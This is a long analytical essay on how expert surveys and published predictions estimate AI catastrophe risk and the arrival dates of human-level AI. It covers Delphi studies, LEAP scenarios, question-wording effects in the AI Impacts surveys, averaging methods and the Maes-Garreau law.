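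The Global Challenges Foundation, which the Swedish financial analyst László Szombatfalvy founded in 2012, also publishes lists of the greatest threats to humanity. AI was among the twelve in its *12 Risks with infinite impact*. According to PJ Media's *Apocalypse Maybe* (2015), the estimate for AI was 0–10%, because nobody knew whether there was a real risk of extreme machine intelligence sweeping humans aside. With that range, AI could rank almost anywhere on the list. According to an account on the website Madan, the report doesn't combine the twelve risks into an overall chance of civilization ending within 100 years.

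The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) covers five risks, and AI appears among them only as "AI in military decision-making". The difference between the two lists may mean that the foundation has stopped worrying about superintelligence, or only that the editors decided to write about something more immediate.

### How five years became "by 2030"

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI, each covering only the areas they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example,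 more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if organizations and governments carried on as before. The figure was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the centralization of power. With practical and cost-effective precautions, these estimates fell to 12%, 12% and 11%.

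The researchers chose five years as a compromise, near enough for experts to draw on visible trends and far enough away for AI to change substantially. The trade publications IDM and PPC Land then put the final year of that period in their headlines, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* and *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, though no expert had chosen it. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a 20% chance that, within five years, AI would either become dangerously good at weapons work or cause millions of deaths. This makes the result sound deadlier than it was, because a $100 billion loss would have counted as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

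The choice of period affects the probability as well as the date. A risk that stays at 0.1% a year adds up to about 0.5% over five years, 1% over ten and 7% by 2100. Three organizers could report those figures as different findings, although they reflect the same opinion.

The harm scale also caused problems. The researchers first set the lower limit for catastrophic losses at $10 billion, but raised it when they realized that some of the risks were already doing more damage than that every year. One panelist, quoted by PPC Land, objected that the scale ignored benefits. If 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 each lost a year's work to AI, the damage would exceed the $1 million needed for "substantial" harm, even if everyone else was better off.

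Saeri and colleagues warn against giving the 10% mark too much weight, because small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below it. They also didn't estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen. Adding up the 24 probabilities would greatly overstate that chance, since one event could count under several headings. And because every risk in the study comes from AI, the results can't show whether AI is a bigger threat than nuclear war or a pandemic.

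### AI's share of the total

LEAP's ninth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), comes closer to measuring whether AI is the dominant global risk. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, panelists estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

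| Median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are far lower than those in the Delphi study, mainly because the event is far worse. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people.

The organizers also calculated what share of all catastrophic risk up to 2100 each respondent attributed to AI. The median was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. A 67% share makes AI the largest risk for disasters of this size, but a 30% share may not, depending on how the other 70% divides among war, disease and everything else.

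Even this doesn't give a year in which AI becomes the leading risk. In the rapid scenario, the median expert puts the risk at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. That is roughly 0.2 percentage points a year until 2050 and 0.1 a year after that. Subtracting one median from another is only a rough guide, but these numbers don't suggest a particular year when the danger begins. The rapid scenario also assumes that superhuman machines have arrived by 2030, so the experts weren't estimating the arrival date.

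Panelists disagreed about what to count as AI risk. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated the main alternatives as separate and substantial risks. If terrorists used AI to design a pathogen, the first group would probably classify the attack as an AI risk, while the second might classify it as a biological one. The ranking could therefore change even if panelists agreed about what is likely to happen.

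In the same wave, panelists considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Assuming it happens by then, both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that it would come by 2035, which for the experts means roughly a 31% chance by that date. Forecasters worked out this date themselves, unlike most dates in the rankings, but the event could easily happen without superhuman AI. Critical infrastructure and cyberattacks were the most common guesses about the cause.

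### How AI can go from dominant to minor

Some simple arithmetic shows how loosely the date of arrival and the ranking of the risk are connected. The numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that superhuman AI will arrive, and a 5% chance that it will cause a catastrophe if it does. Then the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is

2% × 5% = 0.1%.

A pandemic that would be just as deadly has a 0.05% chance each year. The risk from AI is twice as large, so it is the dominant risk if there are no others.

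Someone else might agree about the 2% but put the chance of catastrophe after arrival at 0.5%. Their estimate of the risk from AI is then 2% × 0.5% = 0.01% a year, a fifth of the risk from the pandemic. Both people expect superhuman AI at the same time, since a steady 2% a year reaches even odds after about 34 years. But the first ranks AI as the dominant risk and the second as a minor one, only because they disagree about how dangerous it will be. At 2% a year, AI is a larger risk than the pandemic if the chance of catastrophe given arrival is above 2.5%.

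Severity matters just as much. If the AI catastrophe would kill ten times as many people as the pandemic, the sceptic's 0.01% counts as much as a 0.1% chance of the pandemic, and AI ranks first again.

AI can go from being a lesser risk to the greatest one only if at least one of the numbers changes over time. Suppose the yearly chance that superhuman AI arrives, if it hasn't already, starts at 0.5% in 2027 and rises by 0.1 percentage points each year. If its arrival has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk from AI equals the risk from the pandemic in 2032, when the chance of arrival reaches 1%. If that 5% is lowered to 2%, the two risks are equal in 2047. Anyone who claims that AI will be the greatest global risk "from 2032" is therefore relying, at least implicitly, on an estimate of how dangerous it will be.

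People disagree about that estimate by much more than the example assumes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project involving 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%, about 167 times less. Different arrival dates can hardly explain a gap that large. If the two groups had agreed about the danger after arrival, the sceptics would have had to give superhuman AI at most a 0.6% chance of arriving this century. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. Unless the project's sceptics thought arrival was far less likely than those superforecasters did, most of the gap must come from the two groups' different expectations about what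 happens after arrival.

Specialists disagree among themselves too. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal shows a survey in which AI experts estimated the chance of human extinction within five years. Their answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

### Where the probabilities come from

The best-known review of such estimates, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood…* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), found that 45% of the sources it examined relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to specific data, models or analytical arguments. These included every source on AI. Researchers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from past impacts, but they have no such record for superintelligence.

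Expert opinion is still evidence, and averaging it can cancel out individual errors, but only if experts judge independently and their errors don't all lean the same way. Beard and colleagues doubt this independence because organizers often collect answers at conferences and many of the communities involved are close-knit. They rated simple opinion surveys medium for rigor but low for usefulness and handling of uncertainty.

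They also point out that medians don't combine properly. For example, suppose three people estimate the chance that superintelligence will arrive this century and the chance that it will then cause human extinction:

| Person | Arrival | Extinction, given arrival | Extinction overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Second | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Third | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 2% |

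Multiplying the two median answers gives 5%, but the median of the three people's own conclusions is 2%. If another risk were rated at 3%, AI would rank above it by the first method and below it by the second. LEAP's organizers avoided this problem by calculating AI's share for each respondent before taking the median.

Some estimates were never meant to be accurate. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, give the example of Martin Hellman, who deliberately understated the risk of nuclear war so that more people would take the figure seriously. The economist Nicholas Stern chose a figure for long-term human extinction to justify the highest discount rate that seemed defensible, and appears to have been strongly influenced by the astronomer Martin Rees. Estimates can therefore resemble each other because one person borrowed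 from another. Rowe and Beard also report that the Global Challenges Foundation used the Oxford conference survey, an informal questionnaire, as its only source for the probability of unknown risks.

Beard and colleagues recommended Delphi studies and similar methods for AI because these make experts explain their reasoning and consider other people's. The 2025 study followed this advice, but the method makes clustering in the estimates harder to interpret. Experts who see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own are likely to move closer together, even if the group is wrong. Agreement in the final round is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had never seen each other's answers.

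Baum (2020) replied to the review in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, arguing that probability can't be separated from severity and that better analyses would need a lot of money. According to a summary of their response on a forum page about Baum's paper, Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted that rigorous methods tend to be less accessible but said that the field could easily improve both rigor and accessibility. That seems fair, since many of the estimates in the review came without stated assumptions or uncertainty, and adding them would take very little time or money.

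### What rankings are good for

A ranking can still be useful even if its probabilities are poor, because getting the order right is easier than getting the numbers right. Rowe and Beard distinguish estimates meant for prediction from those meant for setting priorities or helping groups work together. An insurer needs to know how likely a disaster is, but a government deciding what to work on first may need only to know that one disaster is likelier than another.

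Ranking risks helps only when the gaps between them are larger than the errors. In the Delphi study, the order near the top means very little because the scores are so close. The top three risks all had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, and the fourth and fifth had 3.47 and 3.44. The 95% confidence intervals for their chances of catastrophe also overlap heavily, with 16.9–26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.1–24.8% for centralization of power.

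Rankings are more dependable as a record of what worries people. The World Economic Forum calls its poll a *perception* survey and repeats it every year, which makes changes in concern visible. AI, for example, rose one place in the ten-year list between the last two editions. But even the same experts can rank risks differently by worry than by estimated harm. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to name the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most, the category of overreliance on AI and unsafe use came 8th, compared with 20th in the ranking by severity.

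## Experiments on question wording and averaging

AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers are also experiments on how the wording of a question changes the dates people give. Software randomly assigns each person one version of a question, so the groups that see different versions should hold the same opinions on average. If their answers differ by much more than chance would produce, the wording must be the cause.

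In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents fixed-probabilities questions and the other half fixed-years questions, and kept each person on the same kind throughout to avoid confusion. Random assignment also decided who would forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and who would forecast full automation of labor (FAOL). Adamczewski tabulated the raw answers, and these are the medians:

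| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

### A year or a probability

Researchers from the same population gave different dates for HLMI depending on how the question was worded. Those asked to name the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance gave a median of 2043, 20 years away. Those asked for probabilities gave only a 30% chance within 20 years, and their median didn't reach 50% until 2063, 40 years away. The time to a 10% chance also doubled, from 5 years to 10.

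Pooling each half's answers into a single curve gives nearly the same result. Grace and colleagues found a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years (by 2040) for the fixed-probabilities half and within 34 years (by 2057) for the fixed-years half. The published date of 2047 lies between the two. Each half had more than 800 people, so luck is very unlikely to explain the gap.

That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and as large as the 2026 gap between Metaculus users and LEAP's experts. The shift between surveys was still real, since both used the same mix of questions, and even the longer 2023 figure, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. Comparisons with other surveys are much less reliable. If one survey used fixed years and another used fixed probabilities, their results could easily differ by a decade or two even if they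 had polled the same people.

The effect also appears in questions about things other than HLMI. When respondents estimated the chance that machines would be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When others were asked in what year the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. The effect also appears among people who aren't AI researchers. While preparing the 2016 survey, AI Impacts (2017) found the same pattern among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. It called the evidence "modest" and had not seen the bias elsewhere, but the same difference appeared again in 2022 and 2023.

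AI Impacts doesn't give a cause. One possibility is that asking when the chance will reach 90% suggests that it eventually will. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever exist has to type "never" or an enormous number, but can write 0% on a fixed-years question. This can't be the full explanation, because the 10% date doubled as well, and few people should find it strange to suppose that the chance will reach 10% at some point.

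We don't know which kind of question gives better forecasts. A probability for a stated year is easier to score once that year arrives, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. One way to find out would be to compare the two halves' forecasts for the many smaller tasks that AI has mastered since the surveys. Until someone does, averaging the two sets of answers is a reasonable compromise, even though they conflict.

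### Tasks or occupations

Asking about "all occupations" instead of "every task" has an even larger effect. The pooled dates are 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years. The gap was more than 70 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, so it isn't specific to one sample.

It is also the wrong way round, since a consistent forecaster would date FAOL no later than HLMI. Each researcher forecast only one of the two, so no individual was inconsistent, but the random halves of the population contradicted each other.

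Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Anyone worried about a world war could set it aside when forecasting HLMI but not when forecasting FAOL. This seems far too weak to explain the gap between the median chances within 20 years, which were 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. If disruption were the only difference, and if it would rule out full automation, people would have to think there was a 93% chance of science being badly disrupted by 2043.

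The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. People in the FAOL group first forecast when machines would be able to do four jobs: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. They then named a job they expected to be among the last automated and forecast a date for it. After that, they forecast when all jobs would be automated. Many chose work close to their own, with 91 naming a job in computing or mathematics, 77 in the sciences and 56 in healthcare. Having just given a distant date for one job, they could hardly give an earlier date for all jobs. People in the HLMI group did not do this exercise, and may have pictured a generally clever machine without considering which tasks would be hardest for it.

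If that explanation is right, people thought harder about the FAOL question, which is a reason to take their answers more seriously. But thinking about the hardest job to automate might also lead people to overestimate how long it will take, or to imagine jobs being automated one by one when a single general system might learn them all at about the same time. The results don't show which of these happened, because the organizers changed the noun, the order and the opening instruction together. Asking a third group about HLMI after the same list of jobs would help.

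A third possibility is that many people don't see the two events as equivalent. "Occupation" may bring to mind licences, responsibility and customers who prefer a human, even though both definitions told respondents to ignore such advantages and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A LEAP researcher, replying to a critic online, thought it reasonable to dispute that automating tasks is the same as automating occupations.

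Some weak evidence favors the HLMI date. The 19-year projection from progress in researchers' own areas is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But an area such as speech recognition is far narrower than all human work, so we would expect it to finish sooner. Agreement with other forecasters is also weak evidence, because most of them were answering questions that sound more like HLMI than FAOL.

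### Inconsistent answers about extinction

Wording also affected answers to the 2023 survey's questions about human extinction. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. According to AI Impacts, a different random group estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause such an outcome, and their median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than the broader possibility. A third group got the broader question with "within the next 100 years" added, and their median was also 5%.

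A much more extreme case comes from a 2023 experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute on college-educated members of the public. One group was asked for a percentage and gave a median estimate of the risk of 5%. Another group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

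In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) on the survey's methods, Katja Grace doubts that AI researchers who write 5% mean something tiny. She argues that someone who meant 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1. She also points out that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or higher than those from researchers who hadn't. This is a fair defence of the 5%, but Grace also lists inconsistent answers among the survey's most serious weaknesses and calls experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable".

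Adamczewski suggests that if answers depend this heavily on wording, the spread in a survey may not reflect disagreement between experts, and expert opinion about the date may be "undefined or unstable". Someone who has never worked out a date has to make one up when asked, so the answer would naturally depend on whatever the question brought to mind. This explanation may be too strong for the minority who have thought hard about the subject, but it fits most of the evidence here.

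### Three points and a curve

Survey organizers process researchers' answers in several steps to produce a headline date such as 2047, starting by cleaning the data. In 2023 they discarded answers from about 200 people whose probabilities fell as time went on, which is impossible for an event that can only happen once. They also discarded some answers that added up to 100%, apparently because people had divided 100% among the three dates. They changed "2033" to 10 when someone had entered it in a box meant for a number of years, and changed "never" to 100 million years.

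Next, they turn each person's three answers into a complete curve, because the answers can't be compared directly. Half of them are probabilities and half are dates, and "in 20 years" means a different calendar year in each survey. The fixed-years questions about HLMI also used 10, 20 and 40 years, while most others used 10, 20 and 50. The 40 began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the organizers kept it so that the results would stay comparable.

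The curves come from the gamma family, a standard set of lopsided distributions that start at zero and have no upper limit. Two numbers fix the curve, one for its shape and one for its scale. For each person, a computer looks for the pair that minimizes

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²,

where each p is the person's probability for the date t, and F(t) is the curve's probability for the same date.

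A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly, but usually not three. Adamczewski found that the typical fit was acceptable but that more than 15% were extremely poor. In the poor fits, the curve matched two of the answers and was far off on the third, which was always the 10% or 90% answer. One researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which makes the odds 777 times as high.

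The formula causes this because it penalizes a five-point error equally near 50% and near 99%, although moving from 94% to 99% cuts the chance of failure from 6% to 1%. Adamczewski tried a penalty that takes this into account, and then a more flexible family of curves that passes through all three points. Neither changed the pooled result much. Adamczewski isn't sure why, but most of the original fits were decent, and the bad ones may partly cancel out. The fitting method therefore misrepresents some individuals' forecasts but has little effect on the headline date.

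### Averaging people who disagree

Averaging matters far more. Suppose Dana and Emil make forecasts in 2025. Dana's probability rises by 5 percentage points a year and reaches 100% in 2045. Emil's rises by 1 point a year and reaches 100% in 2125. Their median years are 2035 and 2075.

One way to combine Dana's and Emil's forecasts is to average their years, which gives 2055. Another is to average their probabilities for each year and find when the average reaches 50%. That happens in late 2041, when Dana is at 83% and Emil at 17%. The second method gives a date 13 years earlier from the same forecasts here because Dana's curve is so steep. By 2045, Dana is certain, which alone brings the average to 50%.

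The median of two numbers is the same as their mean, so comparing those methods requires a third forecaster, Fay. Fay's probability rises by half a percentage point a year and reaches 100% in 2225.

| | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2027 | 2035 | 2043 |
| Emil | 2035 | 2075 | 2115 |
| Fay | 2045 | 2125 | 2205 |
| Mean of the probabilities | 2030 | 2058 | 2165 |
| Median of the probabilities | 2035 | 2075 | 2115 |

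The median matches Emil's forecast, which is always in the middle. It would not change even if Dana expected the machines next week and Fay expected them in a million years. The mean includes everyone's forecast, so it starts rising early because of Dana and levels off late because of Fay. That makes the group look less certain, which is arguably right, since its members disagree.

The AI Impacts surveys take the mean of respondents' probabilities, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* explains for the 2016 survey. Taking the mean of the years would be useless, because a few very large answers distort it. In the 2023 survey, the raw answers for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI had a median of 20 and a mean of 1,310.

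In a reanalysis, Adamczewski switched to the median and merged the HLMI and FAOL answers, arguing that they are two wordings of one question and that people who cite the survey mostly mention only HLMI. Because more people had forecast HLMI, Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the two equal weight.

| Version of the 2023 results | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
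| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median (Adamczewski's choice) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's rerun of the original method put the FAOL median at 2110, slightly before the published 2116.)

The merged result gives an 80% chance by 2103, earlier than either separate result. This happens because taking the median discounts the large minority who think full automation is centuries away or will never happen. Merging two groups can't produce an earlier date by itself. For early dates, the mean gives HLMI a 20% chance by 2031, mostly because of a minority who expect it very soon and who have much less influence on a median.

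Adamczewski has "high" confidence that the more flexible curves are an improvement, "moderate" confidence in merging tasks with occupations, and "very low" confidence in using the median, although the median has a large effect on the numbers. The median was chosen mainly for convenience, because it gives the same answer whether one combines probabilities or years.

Another serious candidate was the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric result falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. It seems right that a tenfold difference should affect the result. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes the result zero, and many researchers gave 0% or 100%. One can replace those answers with less extreme values, but then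 the result depends heavily on which values one picks.

The 2073 date is roughly the result of giving equal weight to two contradictory sets of answers, so it shouldn't replace 2047 as the true opinion of AI researchers. 2073 is too late if the HLMI question is the better one, and too early if the FAOL question is.

Adamczewski is most confident about showing how much people differ. For 2048, the middle half of the merged forecasts ran from 1% to 60%, and for 2103 from 25% to 100%. FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100 formed one big cluster near 0% and another near 100%, with few forecasts near the average. The narrow band around the average in earlier plots was a 95% confidence interval, which indicates how far the average might move with a different sample, but a casual reader could mistake it for the range of opinion. A band that contained 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost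 the entire plot.

### Twenty, fifty, a hundred

The raw answers also suggest that people favor round numbers. For a 50% chance of HLMI, the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles were 7, 20 and 50 years. For a 90% chance, they were 15, 50 and 100 years. For FAOL, they were 20, 70 and 200 years for a 50% chance, and 35, 100 and 500 years for a 90% chance. Including those for a 10% chance, sixteen of the eighteen percentiles are multiples of five. If people were as willing to write 19 or 23 as 20, only about one in five would be.

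Percentiles show that many people must have given exactly these values, but not how common rounding is. The survey's anonymized data are public, so anyone can count how many people wrote exactly 20. That count would be useful because it affects how much weight a median of 20 deserves.

Rounding is sensible when a forecast is this uncertain. Someone who says "twenty years" probably means something like "a couple of decades", and 19 or 22 would sound oddly exact. Converting the answer to a calendar year hides the rounding. Twenty years from 2023 is 2043, which looks like a precise estimate, though the same answer in 2016 would have given 2036. Pooling the results makes the rounding even harder to see. Averaging the curves combines people who said 10, 20 and 50 years with people who gave probabilities, and produces 24 years, or 2047, which doesn't look round.

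Rounding can also hide large changes in a researcher's forecast and exaggerate small ones. Suppose a researcher rounds every forecast to either 20 or 50 years. If their real expectation falls from 30 years to 18, they will say 20 both times. If it falls from 36 to 34, their answer may drop from 50 to 20.

Rounding may produce a fixed distance when a survey asks for a number of years, and a fixed calendar year when it asks for a date. The AI Impacts surveys ask for a number of years, and the dates where answers cluster move forward with each survey. Müller and Bostrom's poll asked for a calendar year, and three of its four groups had a median of exactly 2040 or 2050. Round years like these stay attractive in repeated polls. Four groups are too few to prove much, and rounding doesn't obviously explain why the pooled date stayed near 2060 from 2016 to 2022, since that date came from averaged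 curves.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's first wave, in 2025, led to an argument about which question its panelists had answered. They read descriptions of three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outdoes any human programmer and finds new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario falls between these two.

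The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, posted in November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. Panelists had no way to say that AI would hardly improve, and the lack of a lower option might raise their expectations. Bouchard noted that Metaculus users, who tend to be optimistic about AI, didn't expect household robots like those in the slow scenario until mid-2032.

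A co-author of the report replied that panelists only had to pick the *best match*, so anyone expecting less progress could choose "slow". Adding more scenarios would have made a long survey longer. Some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. A commenter who had recommended a grant to the institute added that if the level of progress in the slow scenario had seemed absurdly high, "slow" should have received far more than 28%.

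Bouchard's answer to this last point is convincing. Nobody can tell from one version of a question how people would have answered another. A low figure for "slow" might mean that the scenario seemed reasonable, or that the list had shifted people's expectations. AI Impacts could measure the gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations only because it had tried both wordings on random groups. The author agreed that framing always matters and said that LEAP was running its own tests. AI has since overtaken parts of the slow scenario, especially in programming and mathematics, so the scenario's floor was less far-fetched than Bouchard believed, but that doesn't tell us whether the floor swayed the panelists in 2025.

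The clear error was that the report described the answers as probabilities of each scenario. The survey question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one at the end of 2030, so the answers were forecasts of vote shares. Bouchard compared this to an election model that predicts a candidate will get 55% of the vote, which might mean a 90% chance of winning.

The blogger titotal worked through the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). Here is a version of the example. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, 90% of the panel will choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 20% will choose it anyway. The expected share is

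0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

LEAP scores such answers by squared error, so this panelist's best answer is the expected share, 36%. If LEAP used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the likelier case. A panelist who misread the question would answer 23%. A reader could not infer the panelist's belief from any of these answers without knowing how the panelist understood the question and what they thought of their colleagues.

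At least one panelist misread it and said so in the discussion under Bouchard's post. Others probably did too, since the scenarios were more than three pages long. Revising the report can't fix this, because the misreading affects the answers.

By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The original wording had already spread, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025), in a blog post that December, still described the figure as "only a 23% chance". The institute defended asking about the panel because its votes can be counted, which lets LEAP score forecasters and reward accuracy even though people might never agree on which scenario came true. titotal accepted this but suggested also asking for each person's own probabilities, which would have added one question.

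The mistake affected one of eighteen questions. It doesn't undermine LEAP's later date for AGI in the same way, because a majority of the panel either will or won't agree that AGI exists, so it makes sense to give that outcome a probability.

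## Collections of published predictions

Many well-known dates for human-level AI appeared in books, articles and interviews rather than in surveys. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to collect them. They found 257 predictions going back to 1950. Some were arguments with no date, such as the claim that computers can't think because they have no bodies, and only 95 gave any idea of when AI would arrive. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed those 95.

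The collection stops in 2012, but it is still the usual evidence for the idea that AI is always about twenty years away. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Armstrong and Sotala's work as evidence of a "moving horizon" bias of 15 to 25 years, but notes that the dataset is small.

### From a sentence to a year

Very few of the 95 predictions gave both a year and a probability. Stuart Armstrong read extracts from the sources and reduced each prediction to a single year for AI with roughly human mental abilities. If someone gave a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. If someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. For a group of experts, he used the median expert's date. Some people gave a date only for a weaker machine or a superintelligent one. Armstrong did not adjust those dates, because there were few of either kind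 and about the same number of each.

These rules can move a date by decades. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the example of one person who expects AI "in about 100 years" and another who expects it "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but anyone who treats the second phrase as a range will record the midpoint, 50 years.

AI Impacts therefore recoded each prediction as the first year by which it implied that AI was more likely than not. It also removed duplicates, survey results and repeat predictions that one person had made within ten years, and added a few that the collectors had missed. That left 65 predictions. Their median date was 2030 under Armstrong's rules, the same as before the cleaning, and 2037 under the new rule. The means were 2046 and 2067. One of the most distant dates in the original collection, 2207, came from a 2007 prediction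 by Armstrong, who disowned it in *AI timeline prediction data*.

The 65 predictions also came from a fairly narrow set of people. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, traced 46 of them to three groups: the earliest AI scientists (5), a close-knit set of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s (18), and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 (23). One of the futurists co-founded MIRI, which created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Collectors who knew more people in machine learning might have found quite different predictions.

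### Just in time to be saved

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some colleagues hoped to live forever by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, Maes collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared each with the year the predictor would turn seventy. According to Rodney Brooks, another MIT researcher, the two dates matched for every predictor. Maes never wrote up the talk or kept the data.

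Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, stated the idea as a law in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point* and named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In Kelly's version, most of the favorable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly collected predictions of the singularity and found that about half the predictors expected it by a date they would see if they lived to 100. This test is very easy to pass, since a 40-year-old could name any year in the next sixty.

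If the law were true, each person would keep predicting the same calendar year, since their expected year of death hardly changes. Predictors of the same generation would also name similar years. Kelly noticed that 2040 was both the average predicted date for the singularity and the year by which most baby boomers would be dead. The pattern could arise without wishful thinking if, as Kelly suggests, people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death and so place whatever they can imagine before it.

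Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger claim that predictions fall near the end of the predictor's life. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate a lifespan, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The method assumed that people would live to 80, or to their current age if they were already older, as Sotala explained in a comment on *AI timeline predictions*, an earlier blog post about the data. In the blog post's smaller set, the count was 6 of 37 (16%). If dates were scattered evenly over the thirty years on either side of death, about 17% would land in that window by chance, so these results give the law very little support.

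AI Impacts checked this another way, by correlating people's ages with how many years away they predicted AI to be. If people always expected AI to arrive when they were around 80, a 30-year-old would put it fifty years away and a 70-year-old ten, so the correlation would be strongly negative. In the cleaned data it was −0.017, practically zero.

The law might still hold for mind uploading, which is what Maes studied. As AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out, uploading could save someone from death fairly directly, while human-level AI by itself would not. Nobody can check whether the law holds for uploading without Maes's data.

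### Always twenty years away

The other popular explanation is that people who say AI is 15 to 25 years away get credit for working on something important, but will probably have retired before anyone can prove the date wrong. In the database, 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%).

Armstrong and Sotala called the first figure weak evidence, and it is weaker than it looks, because Armstrong seems to have chosen the range after seeing the data. In *AI timeline predictions*, he set out to test the stereotype that predictions put AI 20 to 30 years away. The predictions didn't quite fit that range, but he saw that they would fit 15 to 25 years. Choosing a range because many predictions fall within it exaggerates the clustering. Predictions tapered off beyond 25 years, apart from a slight rise at fifty years, which may only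 reflect a preference for round numbers.

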